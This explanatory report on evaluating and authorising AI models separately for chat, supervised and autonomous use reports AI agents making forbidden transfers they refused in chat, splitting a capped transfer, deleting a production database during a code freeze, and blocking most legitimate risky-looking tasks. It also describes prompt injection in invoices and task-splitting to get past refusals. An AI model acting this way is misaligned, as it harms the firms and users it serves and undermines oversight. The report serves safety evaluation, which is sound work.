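# Evaluating and authorising AI models separately for chat, supervised and autonomous use

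## The three ways of deploying a model, and what an evaluation approves

Authorisation by mode of use is an approach to AI safety in which a developer, a firm or a regulator tests and approves an AI model separately for each way of using it. In chat use, the model only produces text, and any action is up to the person who reads it. In supervised operation, the model acts through software while a person approves or watches what it does. In autonomous operation, it acts within set limits and nobody reviews its actions while it works. The model can be the same in all three modes, but the harm it could do and who can prevent that harm differ between them.

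The models are mostly large language models, programs that have learned from very large bodies of text to answer a request or continue a passage. On its own, such a model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or move money. For that, a developer has to build a harness, which is software that gives the model instructions, tools and some memory of earlier steps, and checks what it may do. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured command such as a request to look up a supplier in a database, the harness runs the command and returns the result to the model as text. The model then produces its next output, which may be another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. A model that has tools and runs in such a loop is called an agent.

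Consider a firm that wants an assistant for its supplier payments. It could build four versions around one model.

In the chat version, an employee pastes in an invoice and the model explains how much the firm owes, when payment is due, and why the total differs from the order. If a wrong explanation leads the employee to pay the wrong amount, the employee still made the payment and could have decided against it at any point beforehand.

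In the approval version, the agent reads incoming invoices, looks up the supplier and fills in the payment. The harness then holds each payment until a clerk approves it. This is human-in-the-loop operation, in which a person must approve each consequential action before it takes effect. The catch rate is the share of unsafe proposals that the reviewer stops, whether the reviewer is a person or a program.

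In the dashboard version, the agent releases payments without waiting for approval. A clerk watches them appear on a screen and can press a button to halt the run, which makes this human-on-the-loop operation. The clerk can prevent the next payment, but would have to ask the bank to recover one that has already left the account.

The overnight version does the same work after the clerk has gone home. The firm has capped each payment and listed the suppliers the agent may pay, and until morning those limits are the only safeguard against a mistaken payment. An agent working unsupervised needs a safe state, a tested condition that it enters when it cannot continue, such as being halted with its unfinished changes rolled back.

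The approval and dashboard versions are both called supervised operation. Each of the four versions is a separate deployment, meaning a specific combination of model, harness, tools, credentials, environment and supervision. Credentials are the passwords and keys that determine which accounts and systems the agent can reach. The only technical difference between the approval and dashboard versions may be one harness setting, which determines whether a payment waits for the clerk.

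### In, on and out of the loop

The loop vocabulary comes from the debate on autonomous weapons around 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon does both without any human input. The report presented this as a common classification, so the terms are older than the report.

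Two days later, on 21 November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It draws much the same distinctions under other names: semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous, and autonomous weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, matches these to a human in, on and out of the loop, respectively. It adds that the definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. Similarly, the quality of the model in the payments assistant does not determine which version the firm is running.

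The word "autonomous" means different things in weapons policy and AI deployment. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) shows that the US directive's term "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons that a human supervises. An AI agent in autonomous operation, by contrast, has no reviewer. Human Rights Watch used a different definition again, counting a weapon as fully autonomous if it had a human on the loop but supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. A clerk who supervises an AI agent through a dashboard that scrolls faster than she can read is also effectively out of the loop.

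The 2012 directive set different permissions for each category of weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons could apply lethal force. Human-supervised autonomous weapons could not select humans as targets, and could engage other targets only in local defence of crewed bases and vehicles, against attacks that were time-critical or came in overwhelming numbers. Autonomous weapons without supervision could use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment. Three senior officials had to approve any other use before development and again before fielding. This was a forerunner of tiered authorisation, which grants permission to act in graded levels, each with its own tests, limits and grounds for withdrawal.

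The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials can approve uses outside its default limits. It does not require a human in the loop for lethal force, although Human Rights Watch read it that way in its 2013 review. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that requirement a myth. In a note on a later dispute over autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the required judgment can consist of assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

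The same gap exists in the firm. A finance director who signs off the overnight version has made a judgment about it, perhaps a very careful one, but she has not approved any payment. Authorising a deployment is different from approving an action, and "a human approved it" could refer to either.

The terminology is still changing. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The new text contrasts current "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 also orders an update of the directive.

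### Levels of autonomy

Cars made graded autonomy familiar to the wider public. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its levels of driving automation in 2014. They run from Level 0, where the driver does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the car monitors the road, and the driver must take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no driver as a backup, but only under stated conditions, such as good weather in one district.

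The difference between Level 2 and Level 3 is therefore whether the driver or the system monitors the road, so a car can be reclassified from Level 2 to Level 3 without steering any better. The levels also apply to a driving feature while it is in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sets out a scale for AI agents based on the role left to the user. It defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be a person or another AI agent.

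| Level | User's role | Who plans and does the work | How the user can intervene | Nearest payments version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user, with help on demand | Full control; the agent carries out no suggestion of its own without approval | Chat |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both, often in parallel | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | None of the four |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which seeks feedback and preferences | Pause the agent and request changes; perhaps no way to take over | Dashboard, if the clerk can also send corrections |
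| 4 | Approver | The agent | Resolve blockers, supply credentials, sign off consequential actions | Approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log; use an emergency off-switch | Dashboard with only a stop button; overnight |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the differences by imagining the same agent handling one request five times, with the user in a different role each time. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and the agent always has the same model, computer and tools (a browser, code execution, document writing and control of the screen). An operator runs the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan and keeps some of the tasks. A consultant comments on the plan, and the agent asks them along the way which literature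 deserves a closer look. An approver sees the plan only for information, and the agent contacts them when it reaches a login screen or needs to confirm the report's format. An observer gets a finished report with code and figures.

The scale is based on who plans the work and how much say the user has, while the three modes depend on whether a person sees a consequential action before it takes effect, so the two do not line up neatly. Approval appears at both Level 1 and Level 4. A Level 4 agent can also be partly autonomous, because the user may specify beforehand which actions need approval. If the firm lists only payments above £10,000, nobody sees the smaller ones before they go out. Level 5 includes both an agent whose log a clerk watches, ready to switch it off, and an agent whose log nobody opens until morning. That difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to let an agent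 release money, and only the distinction between supervised and autonomous operation reflects it.

The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent can have a lot if its task is simple and narrow. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends on the tools available. An agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has less autonomy and more agency.

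This is a conceptual argument. The five sketches show that a developer could hold the model and tools fixed and vary the user's role, and the payments assistant is an example of this involving money. They do not show that the developer always gets the level of autonomy it intended. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the harness stops every payment for approval, the firm chooses the level of autonomy. If the model decides when to ask, the level depends partly on the model's judgment, and therefore on its capability.

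Their proposal for measuring autonomy has a similar complication. In what they call an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a standby user then gives more and more help until the agent passes a chosen threshold of success. The least help that suffices determines the agent's level of autonomy, so the procedure finds the highest level at which the agent can manage the tasks. A firm may have good reason to run the agent at a lower level, and an agent that succeeds alone in the test could still wait for a clerk every time in the firm's harness.

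### What an evaluation measures

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system does harm or could help someone do it. Testers give the system a set of tasks, including some traps, record what it does and score the records against written rules. For the chat version of the payments assistant, they might read its explanations of a few hundred invoices. For the other versions, they would have to connect them to a copy of the payment system with dummy accounts and check which payments they prepared or sent.

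Such tests can measure a model's capability or its propensity. Capability is what the model can do, and testers measure it by trying to get the best performance they can, with good instructions, suitable tools and repeated attempts. Propensity is how often the model behaves in some way under ordinary conditions, when nobody is pushing for that behaviour. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with a changed account number. A capability test checks whether the agent can spot the change when told to look, while a propensity test measures how often it does so unprompted, on a busy day with ninety other invoices. An agent that scores well on the first test may still score poorly on the second.

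People decide what a model is permitted to do, so testing the model cannot reveal its permissions. The firm can express that decision as an instruction ("pay only suppliers on the list") or build it into the harness and the credentials. An instruction is part of the model's input, and the model may fail to follow it. A bank credential that works only for listed suppliers blocks payments to anyone else, whatever the model outputs. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that would record a permission of this kind, the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent may operate.

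An acceptance criterion is a result, fixed in advance, that a deployment must reach before anyone approves it for a mode. To use invented figures, the firm might require that the approval version prepare a payment on no more than two of 200 invoices with altered account numbers. It should write the number down before the test, because people with a launch date tend to find reasons to accept the result they got. A criterion need not be numerical. Under the Department of Defense directive, weapons must complete an engagement within the time their operators intend, and otherwise must break it off or seek further input from an operator.

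Meeting a criterion is evidence about the deployment that the testers ran. A bare chat window is also a deployment, one with no tools and a human reader, though people who test in one often say they have evaluated "the model". If the firm later swaps in a newer model, adds a tool that edits supplier records or takes the clerk off the dashboard, it has a new deployment, and the old result covers only what the change did not affect. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the 2012 directive requires retesting whenever the weapon is changed, to verify that the change has not degraded critical safety features.

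## Why approval for one mode does not carry over to another

The harm that a firm should expect from a deployment over a period, say a month, is the product of four quantities, and a change of mode can alter all of them:

Expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × h

The expected total harm is N × p × (1 − c) × h, where N is the number of consequential actions the agent proposes, p is the chance that any one of them is unsafe, c is the share of unsafe proposals that the reviewer catches, and h is the average harm from an unsafe action that takes effect. This total is an average over time. It holds even if unsafe actions come in bunches, but then most months will be better than the average and a few will be much worse.

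The supplier payments example can be worked through with invented figures. The agent proposes 10,000 payments a month, of which 0.2%, or 20, are unsafe. Each unsafe payment that goes out costs the firm £4,000 on average.

| Version | Catch rate | Unsafe payments that go out | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, careful clerk | 90% | 2 | £8,000 |
| Approval, hurried clerk | 50% | 10 | £40,000 |
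| Overnight, no reviewer | 0% | 20 | £80,000 |

The model and its error rate are the same in every row. The catch rate depends on the clerk, her workload and what she sees on her screen, so the firm can measure it only by testing clerks with the agent.

Without the clerk, the other three quantities would not all stay constant, although the table assumes they do. Her working day limited N, and without her the firm has little reason to stop at 10,000 payments. The average harm rises because nobody notices a mistake until morning, when the money is harder to recover. The error rate may also change, since the agent now has to handle the odd cases it used to leave to her. If N rises to 30,000 and p to 0.4%, 120 unsafe payments go out each month, sixty times as many as with the careful clerk.

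A chat test measures none of the four quantities for a model with tools. It contains no consequential actions, so it gives no value for N. It measures how often the model writes a bad answer, not how often it sends a bad payment. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, describe the difference as one of timing: a chat model decides whether to answer a request, while an agent must decide whether to act while evidence about its permission is still turning up. A model's actions can also differ from its answers. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, found that two older models mostly refused forbidden transfers in text but often attempted them when given a transfer tool. The testers who grade chat answers are not the people who will act on them, so their grades measure neither c nor h.

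Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions cannot be answered without a specified context. Their main example is the phishing email, which looks like any other email. The malicious content is on the linked web page, which the model writing the email is not given. They write mainly about misuse and say the argument applies less strongly to accidents. For accidents, the older tradition of safety engineering supports the argument better. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, such as the road layout and speed limits for a self-driving car, while work on the most advanced AI models typically looks at matters beyond any one application.

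### Errors over many steps

An agent paying one invoice may open a file, look up the supplier, compare account numbers and fill in a form, and it may take hundreds of such steps in a night. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 18% over 200 steps (1 − 0.999^200) and 63% over 1,000. A test that scored each step separately, as a chat test scores single answers, would show a 99.9% success rate.

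The calculation does not require the steps to be independent. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume only that each step is right with probability at least r when all earlier steps were right. A run of n steps is then entirely right with probability at least rⁿ. They use this to decide how far apart checks can be. If the work between checks must be free of errors with probability t, it can have at most ln t ÷ ln r steps, rounded down. With r at 99.9% and t at 95%, the limit is 51 steps.

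Their example is a 100-step task with r at 95%, in which each check repairs 99% of the faults present. With eight checks during the task, the chance that any of them leaves a fault in place is at most 3.8%. A single check at the end leaves a fault less than 1% of the time, because only one check can fail. This makes the single check look better, but only where a late repair is as good as an early one. For example, a check at step 100 cannot reverse a payment sent at step 12.

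Researchers have not settled whether real agents fail at a steady rate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) reanalysed data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He found that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks reaches 99% only on tasks of about 50 seconds.

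Ord has since withdrawn the hypothesis and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves cannot establish this either. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Nearly all the successes on long tasks then come from the easier ones, so the average curve flattens as it would if the failure rate fell during each task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, Zhao finds evidence that the failure rate rises at some point during a task, but this relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In a later release, the result depends on how METR obtained its human completion times. A firm therefore has no safe rule for extrapolating from short tasks to long ones, and should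 test agents on tasks as long as those it plans to give them.

Some errors do no harm, and an agent may notice a mistake and correct it. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely, although a model that reasoned at length before answering stayed relatively stable.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the agent has handled n test invoices without a failure. If its true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any q that would make the record less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a 95% confidence upper bound on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n (the rule of three). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, gives the bound as 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. After 3,000 clean runs, it is about 1 in 1,000.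 With one failure, testers need about 4,700 runs to reach the same bound.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026), a reliability benchmark, plans a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that the chance of damage is below 1%, and few tests of agents are that large.

In the payments example, with 10,000 payments a month and no reviewer, a bound of 1 in 1,000 could also still mean ten unsafe payments every month. If the firm will accept two, the approval version, in which the clerk catches 90% of unsafe payments, needs p to be at most 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 clean runs to show. The overnight version has no clerk, so it needs p to be at most 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 clean runs, ten times as many.

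These figures all assume that runs are independent, but software failures tend to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons. A system may receive many similar inputs in a row that all trigger the same fault, a first failure may corrupt its internal state and make the next more likely, or its environment may become steadily more demanding. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence can make reliability claims too optimistic, though not in every case.

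If the 3,000 test invoices in the payments example came in 30 layouts of 100 invoices each, and the agent's failures depended entirely on the layout, the firm would really have run 30 tests. The bound on the share of layouts on which the agent fails would then be nearly 1 in 10. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore treats drawing a new task and repeating an old one as separate levels of sampling. Current agents do repeat their mistakes. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical work in several stages, the model GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks in one category. Repeated runs can also interfere with one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the usual formulas for repeated trials require earlier attempts to leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. If an agent has already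 paid a test invoice and the testers do not reset the ledger, that invoice will be a duplicate on the next run.

The bound also applies only under the test conditions. If fraud becomes more common, or a large supplier changes its invoicing software, the 3,000 runs no longer represent current conditions. Field records help only if they are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The firm's log would have this defect if it recorded both good payments held back and bad payments released simply as "errors".

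The same test results can support very different claims about use. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider testing an agent on a dangerous task with four milestones. The testers start the agent ten times at each milestone, and it fails every time. They want to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the whole task in use is at most 1%. If each failure in use sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only 10. A harness that gives the agent memory between attempts can therefore invalidate the conclusion even though the test results are unchanged. Both figures assume that success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those in use, which the tests do not check.

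### What else changes when a model gets tools

An agent reads material written by other people, some of whom may be hostile. An invoice can contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to send the money to a new account. A model reads this instruction along with the rest of the text and may follow it, which security researchers call prompt injection. In chat use, the instruction might spoil a summary, but an employee would still have to make the payment. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday assistance tasks, found that risks rose substantially once an adversary could reach tool results or the agent's memory, and that agents relied on both too much. Hostile instructions also make p a poor guide to the future, because a fraudster who finds wording that works will use it on every invoice.

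Some actions cannot be undone. If a chat model recommends deleting a database, an engineer can decline, but an agent with access to the database can delete it directly. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database without authorisation during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the system.

Tools also give a model capabilities that a chat test cannot measure, and an agent can look safe only because it is incapable. An agent that cannot find the payment screen will never send a fraudulent payment, but it could send one once a better model or a simpler tool lets it find the screen. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones, warns against giving systems credit for safety when they simply do nothing at risky moments.

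Finally, harmless steps can add up to a harmful sequence. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) attribute this danger to the unpredictability of agents' actions. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a simulated bank capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum to get round the cap. When asked in chat to move $2,000, the model refused and cited the limit, but when given a transfer tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. A clerk who approved transfers one at a time would have seen two within the limit, so a high catch rate for single bad actions may not hold for bad combinations.

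### Harms that a test of autonomous work misses

An agent can also pass every autonomous test and still be unfit for chat. Suppose the overnight agent has handled 15,000 test invoices without a failure, but none of those tests involved a conversation. If the firm then uses the same model to chat with its suppliers, somebody may ask how to make a poison, or a sole trader may write that his invoice is overdue, he cannot pay his rent and he sees no way out. The invoice tests provide no evidence of how the model would respond to either message.

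Mitchell and colleagues associate several harms of this kind with every level of autonomy, including the lowest. Humanlike dialogue can lead people to trust a system too much or become emotionally dependent on it, even if it has no tools. Ordinary bad advice can also cause harm. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, although the airline did not allow this. As Li and colleagues recount, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a tribunal rejected the argument.

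In the approval version of the payments assistant, the agent writes the clerk a note explaining each payment. A fluent but mistaken note could lead her to approve a payment she would otherwise have stopped. No one reads such notes in overnight testing, so that testing cannot show whether they mislead anyone.

### Does good character carry over?

One objection to approving each mode separately is that a well-trained model has something like a good character, which should show in whatever it does. Similarly, an employer who has seen an accountant tell the truth to her own disadvantage will expect her to be honest with cash. Some carry-over is plausible, since the same trained model produces both the chat answers and the tool calls. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, defends a modest version of this view, arguing that some safety measures make sense for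 the model and others for the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

Good character would lower p, but it would not supply a reviewer or limit the number and size of the payments. Employers who trust their accountant still give her a signing limit. An honest model can still be fooled by a well-forged invoice, because the information that would expose the forgery is not in the invoice. A model that is careful about forbidden actions may also misjudge permitted ones. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. A firm that saw only the first figure might approve an agent that then holds up most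 of its unusual but legitimate payments.

The objection does justify counting chat results as evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a statistical method for driverless cars in which high prior confidence can reduce the required failure-free testing to a feasible amount. A good record in chat might shorten the tests for another mode in the same way. The size of the reduction should depend on how closely behaviour in the two modes is related, which only tests in both can establish.

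### Can any test justify full autonomy?

The opposite objection is that separate approval is too permissive, because nobody should approve the autonomous mode at all. Mitchell and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that risks to people grow as they cede more control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to outweigh those risks. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The researchers base their argument on a review of products and literature, organised by values such as privacy and safety, and do not include measured failure rates.

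Their argument covers a narrower category than autonomous operation as this report uses the term. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. A coding agent left alone with unrestricted access to a company's servers would meet that definition. The overnight payments agent does not, even though it has no reviewer, because it works with a fixed list of suppliers and a cap that it cannot change. Their point about ceding control is still a reason to demand more evidence for the overnight agent than for the approval version.

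A statistical version of the objection is harder to answer. Where one unsafe action could kill people, p has to be so low that no feasible number of clean runs could demonstrate it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses this problem for driverless cars and proposes combining operating results with evidence from design and verification. For the payments agent, such evidence could include a bank credential that blocks payments to unlisted suppliers. A firm can also start small. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme for driverless cars that limits early risk while evidence from safe operation accumulates and supports stronger predictions. Starting small works less well against an opponent, because a clean record on £50 payments is weak evidence about £50,000 payments, which fraudsters have far more reason to attack.

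Li and colleagues argue that human judgment is a structural requirement of any AI system that serves human purposes. They reason that two runs can leave identical internal records even if only one kept to its goal, so a monitor that reads only those records cannot distinguish them. For example, a forged invoice and a genuine one can produce the same log, and someone has to phone the supplier to find out which is which. Adding more monitors does not help if they all read the same log. Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will always keep to a fixed goal, so some checking has to happen while the system is running.

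Their conclusion allows autonomous operation, provided that people or institutions set the goals and standards and keep the authority to revise them. Routine checks can run automatically once someone has validated them. Tasks with mechanically verifiable results, such as settlement reconciliation, can need almost no outside checks during the run. For long, open-ended work, they want checks before irreversible actions and automatic safeguards where events move too fast for people to respond. The overnight agent can therefore be left alone until morning if a person set its limits and can change them.

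Neither side offers a numerical limit on how remote that person may be. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), on AI agents in military targeting, considers the claim that human judgment during development and testing is enough. It accepts that people need not decide every step, but argues that their judgment can become too far removed from the outcome to serve its purposes, which include safety and assigning responsibility. A finance director who approved the overnight agent last week, and knows its suppliers and limits, is fairly close to tonight's payments. If she approved it two years ago and has not looked at it since, it is hard to argue that the payments still reflect her judgment.

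## Experiments that put the same request to a model with and without tools

A good record in chat counts towards approval for tool use only if a model that refuses a request in words also tends to refuse to carry it out. Researchers test this by giving a model the same harmful request in chat and with tools attached, then comparing the results. The user asks for something forbidden, as when a clerk asks the payments assistant to skip an approval. Most requests in a real office are innocent, so the rates in these experiments are much higher than p in the payments example. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the agent carries out half of those, these requests add about 0.05 percentage points to p.

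Early work used agents that operate a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) recounts a 2024 study in which attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat, but 74% of the time when the model controlled a browser and the user simply asked. Two benchmarks from the same period had no chat version for comparison. *AgentHarm* (2024) gave agents harmful tasks that took several calls to simple stand-in tools. *SAFEARENA* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) set 250 harmful tasks, each paired with a similar harmless one, on imitations of four kinds of website. The agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 64% of the harmful tasks, and the one based on Qwen-2-VL-72B refused 0.7%. A tester then split 49 tasks that the Claude agent had refused into innocent-looking steps, and got the agent to comply with all of them. Tur and colleagues concluded from the low refusal rates that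 safety training transfers poorly to web tasks, but they did not test the same tasks in chat.

### Requests that models refused in chat

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) made this comparison directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful, for assistants in finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts come in matched sets of three, 384 of them harmful: one prompt for chat, one for a model with tools, and one for a model with tools and a user who applies pressure. They tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

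Each field has five tools, such as one that starts a wire transfer or one that changes a student's grade. Each tool has one forbidden action, making 20 forbidden actions in all. A short program checks every tool call against these rules. For example, it marks a call as unsafe if the call requests protected data, or if the approval number is missing or replaced by a claim that no approval is needed. On harmless requests, the program marked 1.4% to 3.4% of runs as unsafe, depending on the model.

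The main measure is conditioned divergence:

Conditioned divergence = harmful requests that the model refused in chat but answered with an unsafe tool call ÷ all harmful requests that the model refused in chat

For example, Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call for 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 52%. The measure counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model does not look better or worse just because it seldom refuses.

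| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe calls on requests not refused in chat | Divergence, neutral instructions | Divergence, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 25% | 3% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 8% | 4% |

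The fourth column is calculated from the rates that Gupta and colleagues published, and it helps in deciding how much weight to give a chat test. Llama and Gemma were about half as likely to make an unsafe call on a request they had refused in chat as on one they had not refused. The gap was much smaller for Qwen, which made unsafe calls on 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and 62% of the others. A firm could not have predicted this difference from the chat results, because Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat.

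The last two columns show the effect of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness puts before the user's request. Explicit safety instructions reduced divergence in every model, greatly in Gemma and Llama but hardly at all in Mistral. Even with these instructions, Qwen made unsafe calls on 39% of the requests it had refused in chat. Pressure from the user had a smaller effect than the tools did. It raised divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but not in the other three models.

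Some of the divergence may be ordinary inconsistency, since a model that refuses a request in chat may comply when the user rephrases it, still in chat. Separating this from the effect of tools would require measuring how often each model complies with a second chat version of a request it has refused. The Llama results also vary within the same paper. Its unsafe-call rate is 29% in the main results but between 45% and 61% in the baseline runs for later experiments.

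### Separating the tools from the wording

A larger problem is that the prompts change along with the mode. In Gupta and colleagues' chat version, the user asks for something in general terms, while in the tool versions the user names a particular tool to use. A model might comply more often with the tool versions because they sound like routine technical commands. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the failures to the tools alone.

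In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept each AgentHarm request word for word and changed only what surrounded it. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the average refusal rate across the eight models at each stage.

| What surrounds the request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
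| Chat, no tools | 92% |
| Instructions for an agent, still no tools | 94% |
| Tools present, but an instruction to answer in words | 69% or 77%, depending on the system prompt |
| Tools present and an instruction to act | 53% |

Telling a model that it was an agent had no consistent effect on how often it refused. Models refused less often when they were shown the tools but told to reply in words, and less often still when told to act. The tools' presence accounted for roughly half of the total drop, and the instruction to act for the rest. The total drop ranged from 16 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 84 for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 94% of the requests in chat and 10% when told to act.

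Rodríguez and colleagues used different measures for chat and tool use. For chat, another model judged whether the answer was a refusal. For tool use, they checked whether the model had called the function that the harmful task required. They also averaged over three phrasings of each instruction, so a single unlucky phrasing is unlikely to have produced the result. The presence of a tool can also affect harmless work. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) cites research in which models that had an unnecessary tool did worse on questions they could answer without it.

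### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations to learn why refusals fail to carry over. A model represents each prompt it processes as a long list of numbers. Gupta and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful chat requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a refusal direction, and each new prompt gets a single score for how far its list points in that direction. Earlier work had found that deleting this direction from chat models stopped them from refusing.

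The score was lower when tools were present in four of the five models, all except Llama. A low score predicted an unsafe call in all five. When a prompt that led to an unsafe call was compared with one that did not, the first had the lower score between 76% and 86% of the time. The score might be a useful warning signal for whoever runs the model, though it would still misclassify many calls.

Restoring the score to its chat level eliminated far fewer unsafe calls than this suggests: 13% of Llama's, 20% of Mistral's, 24% of Qwen's and 34% of Command-R's. Gemma was the exception at 90%, but it made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of the runs where an unsafe call was eliminated, the model now called no tool at all. When the models still made a call, it was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time.

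Raising the score enough to eliminate nearly all unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama also eliminated 87% to 90% of their tool calls on harmless requests. A smaller increase in Mistral cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing tool use on harmless ones. The method therefore has some value, but it mostly determines whether the model acts and does little to make its actions safer.

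These repairs may have failed partly because the direction was a poor one. Deleting it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more often in chat, whereas the theory predicts they would refuse less. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that deleting it leaves answers to ordinary requests largely unchanged.

Rodríguez and colleagues offer a different account. In the models they tested, harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart from the model's internal numbers when tools were present, but the signal of harm had to be considerably stronger before the model refused. Refusals were also easier to break with tools. On prompts that a model refused both with and without tools, an automated search for text that would break the refusal succeeded more often, and in fewer steps, when the model had tools. If this account is right, teaching a model to recognise more kinds of harm will not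 be enough, because the weakness is in the step from recognising harm to refusing.

### Refusing in words while acting

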